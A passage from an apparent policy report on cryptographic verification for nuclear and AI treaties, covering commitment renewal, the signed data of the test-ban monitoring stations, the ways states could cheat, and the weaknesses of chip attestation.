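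The correct method is to stamp the document and the old certificate together. If the new hash is the remainder after division by 11, document 10 gives 10 and document 17 gives 6, so the substitution fails. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adopted this method in 2007 as *evidence records*. If only the key that signs the timestamps is ageing, the archive stamps the old timestamps again, but if the hash function is ageing, it has to hash every document again.

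A later reader must also be able to check the old signature. *Long-lived digital integrity using short-lived hash functions* (Haber, 2006) recommends storing the certificates and revocation lists that show the signing key was valid. The equivalent records for a zero-knowledge proof are the exact statement proved, the public parameters, the record of any ceremony and the checking program. If the proof and these records are timestamped in 2031, a country that first sees the proof in 2047 can confirm that it existed before a break in 2045. The proof is then good evidence, unless somebody already had the trapdoor or an attack in 2031.

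### A declaration sealed in 2027

Sealed declarations are harder to renew than open documents, because the verifier does not have the data. The United States could stamp a Russian commitment again by itself, but it would be repeating the mistake of 1991, since the new stamp would not cover the hidden warhead count. Russia has to take part, in four steps:

1. Russia commits to the same data under a new scheme.
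2. It proves that the old and new commitments contain the same data.
3. Both governments timestamp the old commitment, the new one and the proof together.
4. They finish all this before anyone can break the old scheme.

Suppose Russia seals a count of 42 warheads in 2027, to be opened in 2047, and the first scheme fails in 2032.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Russia commits to 42 under scheme A, and both governments timestamp the commitment |
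| 2030 | Cryptographers publish a warning about A |
| 2031 | Russia commits to 42 under scheme B and proves that the two commitments agree |
| 2032 | A fails, so Russia could open the first commitment as 30, but the second still fixes 42 |
| 2039 | Russia renews again on schedule, from B to C |
| 2047 | Russia opens the latest commitment, and the United States checks the links back to 2027 |

If Russia had waited until 2033, the renewal would have been worthless. By then it could open the first commitment as either 42 or 30, so it could truthfully prove that the first commitment agreed with a new one containing 30.

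The proof that two commitments agree works like the coin game. The earlier commitment to three warheads was 2³ × 13⁴, or 6 modulo 23. In this example, the new scheme uses the prime 89 and the bases 2 and 64. The powers of 2 again repeat after 11 steps. Russia picks the random number 2 and publishes 2³ × 64², which is 16 modulo 89.

To disguise the count, Russia picks one random number, 4, and uses it in both schemes. It disguises the two commitments' random numbers with 5 and 1. It sends 2⁴ × 13⁵ = 18 modulo 23 and 2⁴ × 64 = 45 modulo 89. The United States replies with a random challenge, say 2, and Russia gives three answers modulo 11:

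- 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 for the count
- 5 + 2 × 4 = 2 for the old commitment's random number
- 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the new commitment's random number

The Americans check that 2¹⁰ × 13² and 18 × 6² both equal 4 modulo 23, and that 2¹⁰ × 64⁵ and 45 × 16² both equal 39 modulo 89. The same answer, 10, has to pass both checks. If the new commitment contained five warheads, the second check would require 4 + 2 × 5, which is 3 modulo 11, instead of 10. Russia could choose different disguises so that one answer passed both checks, but this would work for only one challenge in eleven. With numbers of realistic size, that chance is negligible.

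Both toy schemes rely on discrete logarithms. A real renewal would usually move to a scheme based on different mathematics, such as a hash commitment, and would need a general proof system to show that the old and new commitments contain the same value. That system has to be sound only at the time of renewal, provided the other side checks the proof then.

### Renewing millions of entries

Proving that the old and new commitments agree for every record would be impractical in a large archive. *ELSA* (2018), a design for storing large datasets, avoids such proofs. The owner gathers the data, their signatures, the existing evidence and the values that open the old commitments, then covers all of it with a new commitment and timestamp.

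Perry and Zhukov's warhead passports would benefit from this. Their one-time setup fixes the hash functions and the proof parameters. At 10,000 updates a day, each country would have made 36.5 million entries after ten years. Proving them all again would take the 260 servers estimated earlier another ten years. Instead, the owner could use the new functions to hash each entry with its old opening and a fresh random number into one Merkle tree, then hand over only the tree's root.

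The drawback is that the other side can detect a false entry in the new tree only by asking the owner to open that entry. The owner then cannot produce an opening that matches both the old commitment and the new tree. The treaty would have to define this failure as a violation, because otherwise a cheating state could call it a clerical error.

Renewal procedures are easy to get wrong. *PROPYLA* (2017), another design for long-term storage, described commitment renewal incorrectly until a correction in November 2018. Both governments should test the whole procedure on dummy declarations before they need it.

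Renewal restores binding because the parties stop relying on the old commitment, but it cannot restore secrecy. If scheme A stopped hiding its contents in 2032, the Americans could read the 42 from their copy of the 2027 commitment, fifteen years early. Renewal also adds some risk, because each new commitment gives them another value to attack. A commitment that hides its contents statistically, such as the one with a long random number, avoids both problems.

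### A deadline that nobody can see

*MoPS* (2017), a modular storage scheme, renews evidence before the end of a signature's or hash's *validity period*, the time in which it is secure. But no one knows in advance when that period will end. FedTech's *Time Stamping Eternity* (2010) illustrated renewal with an imagined break of SHA-1 in 2010, but the first public collision came in 2017. *Renewing cryptographic timestamps* advises acting as soon as anyone doubts a hash function, before it is known to be broken.

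This is good advice for an honest archive, but in a treaty the state renewing its commitment may be the one that has found the attack. If Russia secretly learned to break scheme A in 2029, it could commit to a false count of 30 under scheme B in 2031. Its proof that the two commitments matched would pass, because it could now open the old one to 30 as well as to the original number. The renewal would make the false count binding, and American checks would not detect it.

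Renewal must therefore come before the first private break, which may be years before the first public one. If Russia was three years ahead of the public break in 2032, it had to renew before 2029. If it was 16 years ahead, as the designers of DES were with differential cryptanalysis, it knew the attack eleven years before it sealed the declaration. In that case renewal could not help, but a second, unrelated scheme in the original commitment might, if Russia could not break that one too.

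Haber acknowledges that renewal rests on the "arguably questionable" assumption that the old system remains secure until a definite time after the new one starts. He thinks this is reasonable in practice because attacks on hash functions usually improve gradually, which leaves time to switch. The history of SHA-1 supports him, but that history covers only published attacks. Canetti, Cheung and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Computational Security in Long-Lived Systems*, developed a formal way to analyse systems that run for a very long time and applied it to a timestamping protocol, but no such analysis can determine when someone secretly discovers an attack.

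The type of break also affects the deadline. Philippe and colleagues note that new collision attacks endanger past declarations only if they also help to find a second file that matches an existing hash. Collision attacks have worked against MD5 since 2004, but matching a given MD5 hash still took about 2¹²³ steps by a method published in 2009. An honest declaration sealed with MD5 therefore stayed binding well after 2004. A declaration is not binding if the state already knew the collision attack when it sealed it, because the state could have prepared two versions with the same hash. Pedersen commitments stop being binding as soon as the prover can compute a single discrete logarithm, which lets it open every commitment that uses the same bases to a different value.

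### The odds over thirty years

A scheme with a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year has a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of being broken within 30 years. If a commitment stays binding as long as either of two such independent schemes is unbroken, its chance of failing in that time is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7 per cent.

Surety's experience casts doubt on whether paired algorithms fail independently. According to Haber, the company originally ran MD5 and SHA-1 in parallel. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues published attacks on both within about six months, in 2004 and 2005, using related methods on functions with a common ancestor. Surety switched to SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 in 2005, before the original pair had failed, since nobody produced a SHA-1 collision until 2017. A large quantum computer would similarly break RSA and elliptic curves together.

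The 1 per cent is an assumption too. Surety's four hash functions give a very rough check on it. MD5 lasted 12 years and SHA-1 22 before someone published a collision, while RIPEMD-160 has gone 30 years and SHA-256 24 without one. That makes two breaks in 88 years, or 2.3 per cent a year. Four functions are too few to establish a rate, and the count leaves out secret attacks. AI may also have made the past a poor guide to future breaks. The table shows how much the assumptions matter.

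| Yearly chance of a break | One scheme fails within 30 years | Two independent schemes both fail | Both fail if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| 1% | 26% | 7% | 16% |
| 2.3% | 50% | 25% | 36% |

In the last column, half of each scheme's yearly risk comes from events that break both schemes at once. When each scheme's risk is 1 per cent a year, this more than doubles the chance of losing both, so choosing schemes based on unrelated mathematics can matter more than choosing a slightly stronger algorithm.

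All these figures assume that nobody renews anything. If the states replaced both schemes every five years, a declaration would lose its binding only if both schemes failed within the same five years. If each scheme has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of the other, the chance of this over 30 years is about 1.4 per cent. A fixed schedule also protects against secret breaks, because the states do not wait for a warning. But 30 years of replacements would take twelve sound, unrelated schemes, which is more than cryptographers can confidently offer. New schemes may also be riskier than old ones. AI agents broke eight recent designs in 2026. Replacing one scheme at a time would at least keep an older, well-studied one in use.

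### Changing algorithms without renegotiating

A treaty that named its algorithms in the main text would be very hard to update. Under the test-ban treaty, an amendment needs a special conference and fails if a single member votes against it. The treaty's Article VII provides a simpler procedure for administrative or technical changes to parts of the protocol and its annexes. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and members then have 90 days to object. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. The process can take 420 days, or longer if a member objects, because the proposal then goes to the next conference of all members.

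Fourteen months would have been fast enough to respond to the slow decline of SHA-1, but not to a sudden break. The protocol largely avoids this problem by leaving authentication requirements to operational manuals. The treaty also provides for reviews, normally every ten years, that take account of new technology. None of these procedures is available yet, because the treaty is not in force. It still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, according to CTBTO.

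Rival states could agree that either side may suspend an algorithm at once, but that both must approve any new one. When an algorithm is suspended, a reserve that both sides have already approved and installed would take over. Without a reserve, a state could stop verification by suspending every algorithm in use. The treaty should also specify what happens if a state refuses to renew a sealed declaration. For instance, it could require the state to open the declaration immediately.

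The parties could instead let an outside body decide which algorithms are safe. *Switch timestamp generation algorithm to ECDSA* (2026), a notice from the timestamping company Namirial, scheduled a change on 15 April 2026 from 2048-bit RSA to the elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA, to comply with a European standard and European Union rules. The maintenance took half an hour. Treaty parties would have difficulty finding a body that neither side influences. NIST, for example, kept Dual EC on its approved list for years. Even a neutral body may have the wrong priorities, since breaking ECDSA could take a smaller quantum computer than breaking 2048-bit RSA.

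Keeping old algorithms available can also let an attacker bring them back into use. In 2015 researchers described Logjam, an attack on encrypted web connections that exploited servers still accepting the 512-bit keys American export rules had required in the 1990s. An attacker who intercepted a connection could make both ends use such a key, because the server's signature did not cover the choice of algorithm. In a treaty, a state could get the same result by claiming that its new equipment had failed and asking to return to the old algorithm.

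To prevent this, each signed message should include the version number of the agreed algorithm list, and equipment should reject any version older than the current one. The parties should use retired algorithms only to check records timestamped before those algorithms were retired. If new equipment fails, the parties should use the reserve algorithm or send inspectors.

Sealed hardware makes renewal harder, because a device that cannot accept new software keeps its algorithm until it is replaced. Allowing updates, however, exposes the device to the kind of change that an intruder made at Juniper. Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, describe key management as a challenge even for existing remote monitors in nuclear safeguards. Treaty equipment could require both governments' signatures on every update and carry two unrelated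 signature algorithms from the start. If a device's algorithms still become outdated, the office that receives its data can add a newer signature and a timestamp on arrival, which protects the archived data but not data in transit.

### Signed data from the test-ban stations

The test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System has already had to change keys, algorithms and hardware. Its stations monitor seismic waves, underwater sound and infrasound for signs of nuclear explosions, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Many are in countries that might have a reason to alter the readings, the problem Simmons studied. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, listed by Sandia, proposed a public-key system for signing the data.

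Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the signatures work. Each station generates its keys inside a security token and signs its data with the private key. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which also publishes lists showing when certificates were valid. The data centre in Vienna and the national centres check the signatures, and the Vienna centre excludes data with failed signatures from event detection.

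Stations can change keys without interrupting their data. Guralp Systems' *CMG-DCM User Manual* describes a digitizer in which an operator lists each key with an activation time. Once that time passes, the digitizer signs all later data with the new key. The procedure still requires trained people, and in April 2026 CTBTO held a three-day course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on generating keys and installing certificates.

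Changing the algorithm took much longer. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, reports that the organisation adopted the American Digital Signature Standard in 1999, with SHA-1 and keys of up to 1024 bits. Both later became too weak, so its staff proposed moving to ECDSA in stages. Sandia's slides already listed ECDSA and SHA-2 in 2014. The organisation's own station software runs at more than 100 sites, but its ECDSA version was not tested at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine until 2018. That was 13 years after the serious warning about SHA-1 and a year after the first public collision.

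The delay probably did little harm to the monitoring. Someone who can find collisions cannot change a reading the station has already signed. The centre also compares each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, so a forger would have to fake an earthquake or hide an explosion consistently across many stations.

In August 2017 the maker of the preferred signing token announced that it would stop production within weeks. Miljanovic and colleagues added support for a replacement that cost 56 euros instead of more than 1,000, and tested it in Germany in 2018. *The International Monitoring System Infrasound Network* (Campus, 2024) shows an authenticator from the original manufacturer, Spyrus, in the Cape Verde station after its 2023 reconstruction. It also lists failure to meet authentication requirements among the reasons for upgrading a station.

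The stations will need another algorithm before large quantum computers exist, because those computers would break ECDSA. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* compares ECDSA with HMAC, which is faster and should resist quantum attack, and recommends HMAC for routine data from on-site inspections. But HMAC uses the same secret key to authenticate data and to check it, the same drawback that ruled out an ordinary cipher for the missile silos. A station on a rival's territory therefore needs a post-quantum signature.

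A seismic reading is useful immediately, so a station's signature on it mainly has to hold until the data centre has checked and archived it, whereas a treaty commitment such as a sealed warhead declaration has to stay binding for decades. If renewing that commitment took 13 years from the first warning about its hash function, the renewal would have come too late for MD5, because collisions were found eight years after the first warning.

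## Rigged parameters compared with other ways to cheat

Sound parameters and timely renewal protect only the cryptography, and a state can cheat without attacking it. A valid proof shows only that the committed data obey a rule, not that they are true or complete. If Russia seals a true count of 42 warheads at one site and keeps ten more in a bunker it never declared, every commitment still opens correctly and every proof still passes.

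The usual argument for rigging the constants is that one success lets a state forge proofs for years, that the forged proofs look exactly like honest ones, and that the state can deny responsibility. Other ways to cheat are cruder, but more states can use them.

| Way to cheat | What the state needs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged parameters | Influence over the constants before the treaty starts | A leak, or physical evidence that contradicts the proofs |
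| False data in a correct proof | Invented records that agree with each other | Inspections, re-running the computation, staff |
| Undeclared data centre or warhead store | Chips or warheads outside the inventory, and a place to hide them | Tracking of chips, satellite images, staff |
| Tampered sensors or chips | Access to the factory or the site | Dismantling random samples, comparison with other devices |

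### A gain that lasts

A trapdoor works for every proof made under the same parameters, which can remain in place for years. Dual EC's points, for example, stayed in the American standard for nearly eight years. An invented record, by contrast, helps with only one declaration, and each later declaration has to agree with it.

A trapdoor also makes it easy to fake large amounts of computation. Suppose that 10,000 AI chips run for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and that power meters confirm this. The state declares a permitted training run of 12 million chip-hours and spends the other 9.6 million on a forbidden one. With the trapdoor, it could invent harmless computations to account for those 9.6 million chip-hours and forge a proof of each without running any of them. If inspectors instead re-ran random pieces of the declared work, the state would need invented results that passed this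 check, which would be much harder to produce.

But the state may not need a trapdoor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips use anything from under 1 to about 90 per cent of their theoretical capacity, so estimates of how much computing was done have wide margins of error. If the treaty tolerated a 10 per cent discrepancy, the state could hide 2.16 million chip-hours without forging anything.

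Whether a state can rig parameters also depends on the treaty. It can't if each verifier generates the parameters for the proofs it receives, or if the proofs need no secret setup. Otherwise, the state has to plant its trapdoor while the other side's cryptographers are examining the proposal, whereas it can build a secret data centre at any time.

### Forgeries that look genuine

False data have an advantage over forged proofs for a cheater, because a correct proof about false data is genuine. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites a model's weights with values computed elsewhere and hidden in the training data. Anyone who re-ran the code would get the declared model, and a zero-knowledge proof that the code ran correctly would be valid. Inspectors could require random starting weights and a random data order, and test whether the model has memorized the data it supposedly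 saw last. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments.

A forged proof or false data can't hide the activity from the people who carry it out. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A state that forged a proof about a project of that size would still have to stop its staff from revealing the activity.

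A trapdoor defeats random checking, which catches most other kinds of fraud. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* states that 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one record in a thousand. But if each check consists of verifying a proof, every proof forged with the trapdoor passes, so adding checks doesn't make detection more likely.

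### An act that a state can deny

The evidence that the NSA deliberately planted a trapdoor in Dual EC remains circumstantial. A government caught with an undeclared data centre has a much weaker excuse. Other kinds of cheating are easier to deny than a hidden data centre, since a false entry could pass for a clerical error and a tampered sensor for a faulty one. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check does not show whether the cause was fraud, a cosmic ray or a software bug.

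Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, assumes that states will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. On this model, inspections deter cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100. A 30 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre would deter the state, because the expected penalty is 30. A trapdoor with a 2 per cent chance of exposure carries an expected penalty of only 2, or less if the state could plausibly deny it.

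These numbers are invented, and the real ones would change over time. Baker and colleagues observe that a rational cheat attacks whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it. At first, that would probably be the search for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect secret data centres to be hard to detect and recommend tracking the chips instead. As inspectors got better at finding undeclared sites, rigged parameters would become relatively more attractive.

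False declarations and secret data centres do not help a spying verifier steal anything, so the comparison is different for it. Cankaya's design has the inspected state recompute every hash that leaves the building and retransmit the signal with its own equipment, which removes messages hidden in the timing or the light. A rigged random number generator could get around these precautions, because the secret would be hidden inside the commitments and signatures that both sides had agreed to send.

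### What studies of AI verification rely on

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements depend much more on hardware, inspections and people than on zero-knowledge proofs. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American think tank RAND, propose six layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure properties such as power use
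- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each full layer is meant to verify declared work and detect undeclared work. To keep models and data confidential, the plan uses *Confidential Computing*, in which a chip runs only an approved program and signs the result. It also uses small computing clusters that both sides guard. The descriptions of the layers cover how to create, protect and revoke keys, but not trusted setups or how long the signatures and hashes must stay secure.

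Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for two rival states to trust the same chip. Under this plan, recording devices in a data centre hash its traffic and send signed hashes to the verifier, while the inspected state keeps the data. The verifier later picks random hashes, and the state feeds the matching data into a sealed room inside its own building. Three small clusters then re-run the work, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if all three agree.

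Cankaya calls zero-knowledge proofs a "tentative plan B" that could replace the sealed room if they become efficient enough. They may already be usable for small samples. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, one chip could prove 300 such samples in about 67 hours. Cankaya mentions trusted setup only in a summary of another survey.

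In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also combine special-purpose hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified, where computations can run without exposing secrets. They think a few years of serious work could make this possible. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors can count chips and install cameras.

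*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports that advice. Of six verification methods, it rates only physical inspection as ready to use now. It lists quantum computers among the threats to cryptography inside chips and warns that nobody can replace an outdated algorithm built into the hardware, but none of its 20 entries covers trusted setups.

It makes sense that designs with few zero-knowledge proofs say little about τ. But chips that report on themselves depend on a different secret.

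### A signing key that the maker must keep

In *attestation*, a chip signs a report of the software it is running. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, has keys fused into it at the factory and checks that its firmware, the built-in control software, carries a valid signature. In a typical design, the manufacturer also uses its *root key* to sign a certificate for each chip's public key. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, then the chip's signature on the report.

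Anyone with the root key can certify a chip that does not exist. In the ElGamal example from the first section, the secret key was 7. If this were a manufacturer's root key and the message 12 meant "this is a genuine chip", the key's holder could sign 12 as (10, 10). The signature would pass whether or not the chip existed, because the check only compares 17¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ with 5¹², and both equal 18 modulo 23.

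The root key therefore works like a trapdoor, but the manufacturer cannot destroy it the way participants in a ceremony destroy their shares of τ. The manufacturer needs a signing key for as long as it certifies new chips, and another for firmware updates, so thieves and governments have years to steal or demand these keys. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. If a Chinese company supplied China's chips, Beijing could obtain false reports of its own compliance. If an American company supplied them, Washington might obtain signed firmware that spied on Chinese data centres.

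Stealing a single chip's key does less damage than stealing a root key. Scher and Thiergart warn that the chip's key would let someone fake that chip's location, whereas someone with a root key could certify any number of chips that don't exist.

Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's authority over firmware and giving it to the verifier. This stops the manufacturer from approving false software, but the verifier could then approve software that steals data. Requiring both governments to sign the firmware would be safer, but neither could be sure that the factory had not kept copies of the chips' own keys.

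Long-lived hardware also makes a later break expensive to repair. One design in the 2026 taxonomy puts 10,000 tiny off-switches on a chip. Each needs a periodic licence signed with ECDSA, and the public key is wired permanently into the silicon. Anyone with a large quantum computer could therefore forge licences. The taxonomy cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years to deploy them widely. Work that began in 2026 would lead to wide deployment between late 2031 and 2034, about when the American government's most important systems are supposed to have stopped relying on signatures like ECDSA. Replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion at the price Baker and colleagues use.

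Attested hardware also has more ordinary weaknesses. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security features of this kind from Intel and AMD. Cankaya mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

### When one failure reaches several layers

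Baker and colleagues argue that several largely independent verification layers can compensate for each other's weaknesses. If each of six layers had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 98.4 per cent of the time. Losing one would reduce this only to 96.9 per cent. Trying to evade one layer can also expose a state to detection by another, since a state that secretly modifies its chips needs engineers who might talk.

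This argument is convincing for failures that affect only one layer. But if three of the six layers relied on the same broken algorithm, the detection rate would fall from 98.4 to 87.5 per cent without the verifier knowing.

Some of the proposed layers share algorithms, including one that appears to rely only on people. In Baker and colleagues' whistleblower programme, employees privately review their company's declarations on a guarded computer. The verifier takes a hash from that computer to confirm that the employees saw the same declarations it received. If the state can find collisions, it can prepare two versions of its training code with the same hash. The engineers reviewing the real code recognise it and report no problem, while the verifier tests the false version. The hash comparison would not detect the fraud, though an engineer might still reveal it by describing the code.

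Cankaya's recording devices have a similar weakness. Processors from different suppliers compute each hash and compare results, which exposes a dishonest processor. Comparing results does not help if the hash function is weak, because honest processors will all compute the same weak hash. A state that could find collisions might prepare an innocent version of its forbidden traffic with the same hash, although that version would also have to pass when re-run in the sealed room. Recording two unrelated hashes of everything would be an easy precaution. Since Cankaya wants auditors to be able to re-examine old records with better software, the hashes would need renewal, just as sealed warhead counts do.

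Signatures are probably the more urgent concern, because a quantum computer would break the common ones and the secret discoveries of 2026 seem to involve public-key methods. A break would undermine both chip attestation and the signatures on recorded traffic. It would not affect an inspector's chip count or an on-site power reading. So the number of layers matters less than whether enough of them would survive the loss of a given algorithm. Treaty designers should list the checks that depend on each signature scheme and hash function, then work out which checks would remain if that algorithm were broken.

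### Accusations that nobody can disprove

A false claim of a backdoor can also damage a treaty. Suppose signed reports from American-made chips show that a Chinese training run exceeded the limit. China could reply that the manufacturer has the root key and that the United States forged the reports. The United States could not disprove this from the reports alone, even if they were genuine. After the discoveries announced in December 2026, China could also claim that the United States had broken the signature scheme.

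ISO dropped the Russian cipher Kuznyechik on suspicion, without proof. The suspicion was reasonable, but a state facing an unwelcome inspection result could raise similar doubts about almost any algorithm its rival had designed.

Dismissing all such objections would protect a state that really had planted a backdoor, but accepting them all would let any violator discard the evidence. Cankaya describes the same dilemma for technical faults. If states can explain every anomaly as a malfunction, inspections stop deterring violations, but if they treat every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

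Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages. The verifier first asks for an explanation, then investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely. If doubts remain, it can demand more intrusive checks and, in an extreme case, a temporary shutdown of some or all of the state's AI computing clusters. The same approach could work for suspected backdoors. A state with an objection to an algorithm would have to raise it before seeing the result of an inspection that used the algorithm. A later objection, which might be honest if someone had just discovered an attack, would leave the result in place but require the parties to repeat the test by another method.

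A test is easiest to repeat if the inspected state still has the data, because it can then make a new proof with different parameters or let both sides' computers re-run the work. A state that has deleted the data can avoid the new test, so the treaty should treat missing records as a violation. Cankaya's system similarly fails a state that cannot produce the data behind a hash. The parties cannot repeat measurements of past events, such as last year's power use, so they would need at least two independent records from the start.
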